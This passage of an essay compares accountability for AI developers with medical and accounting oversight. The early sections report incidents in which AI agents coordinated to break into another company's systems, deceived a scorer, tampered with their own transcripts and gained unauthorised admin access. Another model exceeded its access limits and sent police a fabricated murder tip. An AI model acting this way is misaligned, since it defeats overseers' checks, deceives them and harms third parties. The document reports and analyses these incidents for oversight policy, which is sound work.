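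Here, too, closer study changed the first explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the exercise. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Many had found that they could not solve their tasks honestly, and they treated a check on how they had reached their answers as a risk, though OpenAI had not set one up. The new explanation is more worrying because it involves large groups of agents working together to deceive the scorer.

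The investigation also benefited from the return visits. OpenAI had originally planned for two days, and at first supplied about 285 transcripts chosen because they contained signs of the break-in. These transcripts could show how agents attacked, but not how many of the agents on the message board took part or refused. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI gave them a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first and was chosen by whether an agent had used the message board. It showed that more than 90% of the agents active on the board before the attack soon joined in the attack.

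The evidence had other weaknesses. Some agents had tampered with their own records. Agents had also gained administrative access to the message system before OpenAI copied the messages, so they might have altered or deleted some. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have affected their conclusions but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a prudent way to stop a dangerous system, but it prevented the kind of replays that overturned Anthropic's first explanation. The investigators had to infer motives from the agents' writing, the method Anthropic had just found misleading. For example, they relied on the agents' written reasoning when they reported that agents tampered with transcripts to deceive the scorer, not people. A replay could have tested whether the agents would also have deceived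 people.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and described one plainly deceptive act in a way that hid the deception. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

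### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. This left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. The inquiry therefore did not cover the warning about weak monitoring that two employees had reportedly sent to executives.

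The agreement also excluded three questions that METR had recommended asking after any such incident: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could describe the agents' motives but could not determine where those motives came from. By METR's standard, their work was only part of a root-cause investigation.

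OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators noted where they had left out something important, and wrote that no other redaction mattered to their conclusions.

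They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI. In a footnote, they acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this concern had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

Critics replied that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. If OpenAI disliked the results, it could withhold the free computing that the investigators needed, restrict their access or not invite them back, whereas the US transport safety board does not depend on airlines to invite it to investigate accidents. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

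On the other hand, OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice extended their visit to let them see more. Nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. The published report is unflattering, describing hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company. METR argues that the arrangement sets an excellent precedent. Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning.

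The critics are right about who held the power, and the footnote supports much of their case. But their objection is a stronger reason to doubt the choice of questions than the answers. The finding that OpenAI's agents had organised themselves on such a scale is fairly credible, because OpenAI had no obvious interest in it. Readers should be more careful about what is missing, since OpenAI set the dates and agreed in advance what the investigators would not examine. The report is a useful precedent for giving outsiders raw records early, but it should not become one for letting a company define the inquiry into its own incident.

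The investigators praised OpenAI's researchers for being so forthcoming, and this openness was the part that worked best. It may also be harder to repeat after the disputed dismissal of Korbak, METR's technical contact, because the next researcher an investigator approaches may be more guarded.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The large incidents led Anthropic to look for smaller ones. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required payment or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the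 White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The company said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour was much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. These are good reasons, but the missing detail left readers with little idea of what a "sensitive form" might be.

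Philadelphia's police department gave an example the same day. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had sent a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to randomly chosen websites to complete tasks. Late on July 18, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented eyewitness account. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

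The email that should have alerted the police went to a spam folder, so the tip apparently did no harm. The lack of harm was luck, so it is weak evidence of how serious the behaviour was. If detectives had seen the email, they might have spent days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. A developer that ranks incidents by actual impact will put this one near the bottom, even though the model fabricated evidence in a murder case.

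The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time. It found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model had sent it, and the police knew by October 9 at the latest. Faster notification could have shortened the delay by at most 11 days, whereas weekly log checks could have shortened it by about two months.

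## What medicine's record shows

Doctors have been handling adverse findings about their own work for much longer than AI developers have. They have done so mostly through self-regulation, in which a profession's own members, or bodies they fund, oversee it.

In the United States, state licensing boards decide who may practise medicine and can suspend or revoke a licence. Hospitals decide which doctors may treat patients on their premises, a permission known as clinical privileges. To judge whether a doctor should keep those privileges, hospitals use peer review, in which doctors assess their colleagues' competence and conduct.

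### Peer review behind closed doors

Peer reviewers usually work at the same hospital as the doctor they judge. *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) cites a survey in which outsiders did less than 1% of the reviewing at 87% of hospitals. The law also protects the reviewers. A 1986 federal act shields them from claims for damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts and gave the doctor a fair hearing. Every state except New Jersey keeps at least some peer review evidence out of court, and all but ten states require the hospital to keep it confidential.

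Supporters of this secrecy argue that it makes doctors candid. A surgeon who expects a patient's lawyer to read the minutes will be careful about calling a colleague's operation a mistake. Reviewers also used to fear that the colleague would sue them. *State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow, 1999) recounts the case of Timothy Patrick, who declined to join a clinic whose doctors dominated the only hospital in Astoria, Oregon. The hospital's medical staff later recommended ending his privileges. Patrick sued, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled.

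His case also supports the other side, because an appeals court found substantial evidence that the clinic's partners had used peer review to harm a competitor. Benson and colleagues argue that secrecy allows reviews to be too harsh or too lenient, since nobody outside can challenge them. They would abolish all the legal protections.

Redding Medical Center in California is an extreme example of leniency. In *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Levine and Wolfe (2009) cite a study which found that two doctors there performed unnecessary heart procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002. One of them earned the hospital so much money that he could block peer review. In 1999 state inspectors found that the hospital did not regularly review its heart surgery. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, found the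 same fault and asked the hospital to correct it, but immediately renewed its accreditation for three years. The abuse ended only after a whistleblower complained and the FBI raided the hospital.

Scheutzow compared states to test the argument that legal protection encourages candid peer review. If it does, hospitals in states with stronger protection should discipline more doctors. According to Benson and colleagues, the only state measure that made a difference was a strong penalty for failing to report disciplinary action. This is evidence against the argument, but it doesn't refute it. Scheutzow concedes that the best peer review might catch problems so early that the hospital never has to discipline anyone, so a low number of disciplinary actions could be a sign that it works.

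### Doctors who know about a dangerous colleague

Peer review also depends on somebody raising a concern. In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) asked American doctors in seven specialties whether they had reported colleagues. Of the 2,938 eligible doctors in a random sample, 1,891 (64%) replied. In the previous three years, 309 of them had direct knowledge of a colleague at their workplace who was incompetent or impaired, for example by alcohol or illness. About two thirds of the 309 had reported the most recent case to someone in authority.

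| Reason for staying silent at least once in three years | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was dealing with it | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished too severely | 9% |

The most common reason for not reporting a colleague, the assumption that someone else will, is a problem for any organisation that relies on many people noticing the same fault. If three doctors know a colleague should be reported and each independently has a 67% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 96%. But if each assumes the others will act, their decisions are no longer independent, and possibly none of them will.

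Where doctors worked seemed to matter too. About three quarters of doctors in hospitals and medical schools had reported the colleague, compared with 44% of those who practised alone or with one partner. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may depend on other doctors for referrals. Doctors trained abroad were also less likely to report (45%, against 73% of those trained in the United States), perhaps because they felt more vulnerable.

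The true rate of silence is probably higher, since people don't like to admit to it. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the colleagues were in fact incompetent. Incompetence is often a matter of judgement, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so some of the silent doctors may have been unsure. DesRoches and colleagues recommend stronger outside regulation, protecting the identity of doctors who report, and telling them in confidence what came of their reports. The last proposal would be inexpensive and would directly address the second most common reason for staying silent. AI companies could make the same promise in their whistleblowing policies.

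### Bristol

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England in September 1988. He soon noticed that heart operations on children took longer there than at his previous hospital. The heart surgery unit's own annual report for 1989/90 put mortality in children under one at 37.5%, against 18.8% nationally. The report circulated inside the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to it, according to *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, a chapter of the Bristol public inquiry's final report.

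In August 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, the senior manager responsible for the hospital, that mortality in open-heart surgery on babies was "one of the highest in the country". The letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance replied only about that. Bolsin recalled a meeting at which James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, rebuked him for telling outsiders. Wisheart denied that the meeting took place. Bolsin said a senior colleague advised him at a later meeting to "keep his head down".

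From 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, tabulated the results of operations on 233 children. Bolsin showed data to professors, managers and an official at the Department of Health. Several advised him to verify the figures and share them with the surgeons. The advice was reasonable, and the figures contained an error, for which he apologised. Bolsin kept the figures from the surgeons because he feared losing access to the records. Wisheart told the inquiry that he first heard of Bolsin's data in February 1995.

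But the people who doubted Bolsin's figures could have ordered a check themselves, and for years none did. The surgeons had been reassured by the results for 1990, when mortality fell to 12.8%, but it was back at 30% the next year. When another anaesthetist presented rough figures at a meeting in January 1994 and mixed up two age groups, colleagues told him his data must be rubbish, and he sat down. That April, Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

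Officials outside the hospital also did little about the warnings they received. Norman Halliday, whose advisory group had designated Bristol as a specialist centre, set aside a Welsh professor's warning in 1986 because no data came with it. He received data on deaths in 1992, but said he took no action because nobody had told him the data showed a problem. In July 1994 another official, Peter Doyle, received an envelope of Bolsin's data and filed it without looking at it. He did write to ask what the hospital was doing. Roylance replied that the board was aware of the problem, but nobody had told the board about it.

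On January 11, 1995, nine doctors met to decide whether to go ahead the next day with a difficult operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. They agreed to consider only clinical factors, and nobody objected on those grounds, though Bolsin opposed the operation for other reasons. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the unit but did not mention it. Joshua died after the operation.

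Doyle then wrote that further heart surgery on infants would be "extremely inadvisable" and pressed for the outside review. Two specialists from other hospitals visited within a month. After they reported, Wisheart gave up almost all surgery on children, and the hospital either postponed complex operations until a new surgeon arrived or sent the children elsewhere. The reviewers thought the available data weak, so they had no better evidence than the hospital had had for years, but the hospital had to answer them, which it had not had to do with Bolsin.

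The Bristol Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* (2001) estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than in a typical English unit. It blamed a "club culture" that gave a few people too much control. It also found that no organisation was responsible for monitoring the quality of care, though each had thought another was doing it.

The inquiry made almost 200 recommendations, including published results, regular checks on doctors' competence and a duty to be open with patients when something goes wrong. Regular checks on all British doctors did not begin until 2012, and hospitals in England did not have a legal duty of candour until 2014, after a further scandal in Stafford. Heart surgeons began publishing their results much sooner.

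Surgery at Bristol improved before the inquiry reported. In the BMJ in 2004, Paul Aylin and colleagues found that mortality in open-heart operations on children under one had fallen there from 29% in the early 1990s to 3% in the three years to March 2002. Across the English centres it fell from 12% to 4%, so part of Bristol's improvement would probably have happened anyway. The rest was due more to the new surgeon and the reorganised unit than to the inquiry's recommendations. The inquiry's more lasting contribution was to make comparison between hospitals routine, so that a unit with twice the usual mortality would be hard to overlook.

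### The National Practitioner Data Bank

American hospitals used to get rid of incompetent doctors quietly by letting them resign, and the next hospital knew nothing about it. Congress tried to stop this by creating the National Practitioner Data Bank in the same 1986 law that protects peer reviewers. The data bank opened in 1990, and hospitals must consult it before granting a doctor privileges and again every two years. Its records include malpractice payments and disciplinary actions by licensing boards.

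A hospital has to report any action that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days because of incompetence or misconduct. It also has to report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation, or in return for not being investigated.

Hospitals could avoid reporting a doctor by keeping a suspension under 31 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Questions Database That Tracks Disciplined Doctors* reported that, according to hospital officials and patient advocates, a growing number of hospitals were suspending doctors for 29 days. A member of one medical board told Levine and Wolfe that hospitals also gave doctors leave of absence instead of suspending them. In a study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, 20% admitted to making more use of measures that avoid a report. The most common were monitoring doctors (13%) and sending them on courses instead of restricting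 them (12%), while only 5% gave more suspensions of under 31 days. This kind of avoidance is hard to prove because monitoring and training can be good responses to a mistake.

Some of the gaps are now smaller. The National Practitioner Data Bank's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* bases reporting on how long a restriction affects the doctor, whatever the hospital calls it. A doctor who resigns during an investigation goes on record even without knowing about it. But if a supervisor only reviews the doctor's work afterwards, the hospital has nothing to report.

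Before the Data Bank opened, the government expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year, and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Levine and Wolfe found the average had been 650 a year. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported anyone. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter regulation, but the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Is Hospital Peer Review a Sham?* (2009) called their report largely correct, even though its writer usually recoils from Wolfe's attacks.

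There are innocent explanations too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Reporting to the National Practitioner Data Bank* (1995) accepted that the early estimates rested on little hard evidence and that few doctors might have serious problems. A small rural hospital could easily go years without having to discipline anyone. That explanation is less convincing for large hospitals. In Massachusetts, 18 hospitals with at least 300 beds reported nobody in the Data Bank's first three years and four months.

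Differences between states also suggest that some hospitals chose not to report. Levine and Wolfe describe Scheutzow's finding that hospitals in states with strong penalties for not reporting were 40% more likely to have reported someone over five years than hospitals in states with none. For 100 typical city hospitals, that meant about 11 more reports. Only three states allowed fines of $5,000 or more, so the comparison may reflect other ways in which those few states differ from the rest. The federal penalty is heavier, since a hospital that persistently fails to report can lose its legal protection for three years. But the government never imposed it in the first 18 years, and hospitals had little reason to expect that it would.

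Even when hospitals did report doctors, state medical boards often took no action. This was true for 55% of the 10,672 doctors reported between 1990 and 2009, according to Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*. The boards may have had good reasons in some cases, but the law that required hospitals to report did not require boards to respond.

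AI developers' safety frameworks also depend on thresholds, and a company can be tempted to keep a finding just below one. A rule based on what happened, like the Data Bank's current guidance, is harder to evade than a rule based on how the company labels the event.

### Safer anaesthesia

Anaesthetists examined their own safety record in the mid-1980s partly for financial reasons. At Harvard's hospitals, they made up 3% of the doctors covered by the hospitals' insurer but accounted for about 12% of its payouts. Their national society started the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases to find out what had gone wrong. The files named patients and doctors, but the project published only the patterns. In one common pattern, the patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. In a 1989 analysis of 1,175 claims, reviewers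 judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries.

Harvard's hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985, and the national society adopted similar ones in 1986. Compliance was easy to check. For example, an anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout and record blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. Some insurers charged less to anaesthetists who complied.

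John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, counted serious accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among relatively healthy patients. He found 10 in about 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two thirds, but with so few accidents that could have been luck. Even if the standards had made no difference, there was about a one in five chance that no more than one of the 11 accidents would happen in the later period.

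Larger claims about safer anaesthesia are also open to question. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that anaesthesia deaths had fallen from one in 5,000 in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 to 300,000. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, replied in 2002 that studies counted these deaths differently, and put the rate at that time at about one in 13,000. A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have their blood oxygen monitored or not. Monitoring detected far more episodes of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce complications or deaths. However, deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial this large could easily have missed a benefit.

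The Closed Claims Project found in 2006 that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, before the new monitors became common. Better drugs and training probably contributed. It's fair to conclude that anaesthesia became much safer and that the standards changed what anaesthetists did, but we don't know how many lives the standards saved.

The project also shows that findings can reach the people who could use them without breaching confidentiality. Insurers could share their files because the names stayed private, and every anaesthetist could read the conclusions. Aviation's confidential reporting depends on a similar arrangement, but hospital peer review usually keeps both the names and the lessons within the hospital.

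### Admitting errors in Michigan

Lawyers often advised hospitals to admit nothing after a mistake. From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals instead investigated each complaint, told patients what they had found, and offered compensation if poor care had caused an injury. If they judged the care reasonable, they explained why and defended it in court.

In a 2010 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the programme was fully in place. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospitals spent less on both compensation and lawyers.

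The study had no comparison group, and Kachalia and colleagues noted that malpractice claims may have been falling throughout Michigan. It also measured claims, so it can't show that patients suffered fewer injuries. But the results are good evidence against critics' prediction that disclosure would lead to many more lawsuits.

State law helped by making patients give notice about six months before suing, which gave the hospitals time to investigate and answer. It also helped that the university insured itself, so it kept what it saved. Under its policy, patients received an answer that a lawyer or another doctor could test, whether the hospitals accepted a claim or explained why they rejected it. AI developers have a similar choice between acting on a safety finding and rejecting it with reasons.

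### Drug trials and rejection letters

Drug companies run most of the trials of their own products, much as AI developers run most of their own safety tests. In the United States, drug companies must submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but for a long time they could choose which ones to publish in journals. In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the submitted and published results for 12 antidepressants.

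| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 antidepressant trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, so the bias exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them, but rejection would not explain why 11 disappointing trials were published as successes.

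In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered in advance. A 2007 law then required companies to register most trials and post their results. In 2022, Turner and colleagues found that journals had published seven of 15 negative trials of four newer antidepressants as negative, compared with three of 36 for older ones. The new rules are a likely reason for the improvement, although public criticism may also have helped. Compliance with the law was still poor. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in the Lancet that only 41% of trials had posted results within the one-year deadline. The FDA could impose large fines but had not yet fined anyone, just as the government had never penalized hospitals that failed to report doctors.

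When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing its objections. The FDA used to keep most of these letters confidential, so investors and patients relied on what the company chose to announce. In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 with the companies' press releases. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for 13 others the press release did not match any of the FDA's statements. Overall, the press releases covered 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%.

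That percentage makes the companies look worse than they were, because a press release is short and many of the FDA's points were technical. Omissions of important points are harder to excuse. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and only 19 of the matching press releases mentioned the request. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned those deaths.

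In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, mostly about drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some about drugs it had not approved, and promised to release future letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed. A company can still write a flattering press release, but anyone can now compare it with the letter. Readers have the same reason to doubt a developer's summary of an outside tester's report. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by printing Apollo's own summary of its findings on Claude Opus 4. Repeating Lurie's comparison on the newer letters would show whether companies have become more candid now that readers can check.

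## What accounting's record shows

When an accounting firm audits a company, it examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that the audited company usually also chooses the auditor. The auditor therefore has the same reason to be lenient as a tester paid by an AI developer. Experiments on auditors' judgement suggest that even honest auditors may favour the client.

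Listed companies can't avoid an audit, however, whereas an AI developer that dislikes outside testing can often do without it.

### Firms reviewing one another

From 1977 to 2002, American accounting firms largely regulated themselves. Firms that audited listed companies joined a section of their professional institute and reviewed each other's work every three years, according to CNN Money (2002). The reviewers tested whether a firm followed its own quality controls, meaning the rules, training and checks meant to keep all its audits sound. The Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, supervised the reviews, according to its *Annual Report* (2002).

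Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $1 million a week for auditing and consulting, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). Deloitte, another large firm, was due to report on Andersen's quality controls and extended its review to Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron was based.

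A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. Deloitte had examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte also criticised how Andersen documented some of its work and how it communicated with clients' audit committees.

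Deloitte was judging Andersen's system of controls, and a firm with decent controls can still do one terrible audit. But Deloitte's clean result was no use to anyone deciding whether to trust Andersen. Deloitte also had little reason to be harsh, since a rival would soon be reviewing Deloitte.

Peer review did have some value, since clients evidently found the reports informative. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox studied about a thousand reviews, mostly of smaller firms, and found in 2005 that firms gained clients after a clean report and lost them after a critical one.

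The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. Its chairman told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the board could not oversee the profession effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so" (Bowsher, 2002). An AI tester with too little access to reach a conclusion could follow this example and refuse to put its name on the assessment. Andersen collapsed later in 2002, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned its conviction for obstructing justice.

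### The 12-month rule

Congress replaced peer review in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body with its own full-time inspectors. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, and the companies whose accounts need auditing pay most of its costs. The PCAOB handles criticism of a firm in six steps:

1. Inspectors examine parts of selected audits and the firm's quality controls. They inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years.
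2. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it.
3. The PCAOB issues the report. The public part describes audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays private.
4. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show that it has dealt with the criticism.
5. PCAOB staff assess the fix and recommend a verdict, and the board's members decide.
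6. If they find the fix inadequate, the firm can ask the SEC within 30 days to review the decision. Unless the SEC overturns it, the criticism becomes public.

An accounting firm can keep its review findings secret only by making a change that satisfies someone else. This gives it a reason to act that hospitals lack, since they can keep their peer reviews secret whether or not they correct the problem.

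According to PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the staff consider whether a firm has made a real change and whether that change addresses the criticism, is well designed, was put into practice in time, and works or probably will. They expect more when the same criticism recurs, and may then treat training or internal messages as too weak on their own. A firm that can't finish within 12 months can still pass if it shows serious progress and has a plan with milestones.

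The PCAOB first published criticism of quality control at one of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2011, when it released part of an old report on Deloitte. Publication has since become almost routine for some firms. In February 2025 the PCAOB published criticism of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from their 2021 inspections, the fourth year in a row for both (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*, 2025). A month later it published criticism of EY for the third time in a row (Ho, *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*, 2025). On September 1, 2026, it expanded two more reports (PCAOB, 2026).

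This evidence doesn't give a failure rate. PCAOB's *Remediation* page links to a list of firms that failed to satisfy the board, but criticisms that firms fixed in time stay private and aren't on the list. The rule could be working well in many cases that the public never sees.

Still, a firm that has had criticism published four years in a row can't be very afraid of publication. The threat may be stronger for small firms. In 2014 Albert Nagy found that they lost clients after the PCAOB published criticism of their quality controls. A multinational company that wants to leave a Big Four auditor has few others to choose from, and customers of leading AI developers also have few alternatives.

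The process is also slow. The public waited more than four years to see the criticism of EY from the 2020 inspections, because the 12 months allowed for a fix start only when the report is issued, and the fix is assessed after they end. An AI developer would have replaced the model several times by then. A rule for developers would need a much shorter deadline for the fix, and a deadline for assessing it.

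### Whether inspections improve audits

Researchers can't directly observe whether an audit was good, so they look for indirect signs. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed American inspections and some in countries that refused them. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the comparison does at least include a group without inspections.

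In a 2020 paper, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the fact that inspections began at different times for different companies' auditors. They found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the new oversight, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. Mark DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reform. The auditors that left had been worse on average, and their clients' new auditors were more willing to issue warnings. Some of the benefit may have come from driving out weak firms instead of improving the rest.

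*Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025) reports that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 29% of the audits they examined in 2020, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky. A rising rate could mean worse auditing, stricter inspectors or a riskier selection.

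### KPMG and the inspection list

Inspecting a sample of a firm's audits is useful only if the firm doesn't know which ones will be chosen. In 2015 a PCAOB employee left for KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, and took confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the inspectors would examine. Others at the PCAOB later passed on newer lists. Senior people at KPMG used them to have staff go back over the selected audits before the inspectors arrived.

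In early 2017 a KPMG partner learned that an audit was on a leaked list of those the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect, and reported the leak. KPMG told the PCAOB and the SEC, and dismissed five partners and another employee. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 300 of them badly, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 15 bad ones. If the firm learns beforehand which audits were chosen and repairs those 15, the inspectors will find none, although 285 bad audits remain. Similarly, an AI developer could train its model on a tester's prompts, so that the model passes the test but still fails on other prompts.

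The SEC's penalty also covered cheating on KPMG's internal training tests. Auditors had shared answers, and some had altered a web link to lower the pass mark. The SEC had ordered some of this training as a remedy after an earlier audit failure, and attendance records and test scores would have made that remedy look complete.

### The oversight board in 2026

The 12-month rule still applies, but the PCAOB, which enforces it, is much weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). A 2010 Supreme Court ruling allows the SEC to dismiss members without giving a reason.

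In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The same month its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined a plan to revamp inspections (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its penalties had already fallen by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, though Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that this was still above the average for the previous five years.

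On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB reported that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% before that. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%. EY attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

The post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical of the drop. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, and the post puts the odds that the overall drop was due to chance at one in 14,000. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but none explaining this one. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to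 remove some findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

If inspectors chose audits in the same way in both years, chance can't explain the improvement in the figures. But the figures can't show whether auditors got better or inspectors became more lenient. The law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't compare the drafts with the final versions. Outsiders could have the same difficulty judging a regulator of AI developers, unless it published how many findings it withdrew after a developer objected and why it withdrew each one.

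### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court has required heavily polluting factories to have environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than taking all the measurements would usually have cost, which suggests that some auditors made up their readings.

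Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution control board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the existing one.

| | Usual system | Experiment | Statewide system in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Random assignment by software |
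| Payment | Agreed with the plant | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year | A fixed fee |
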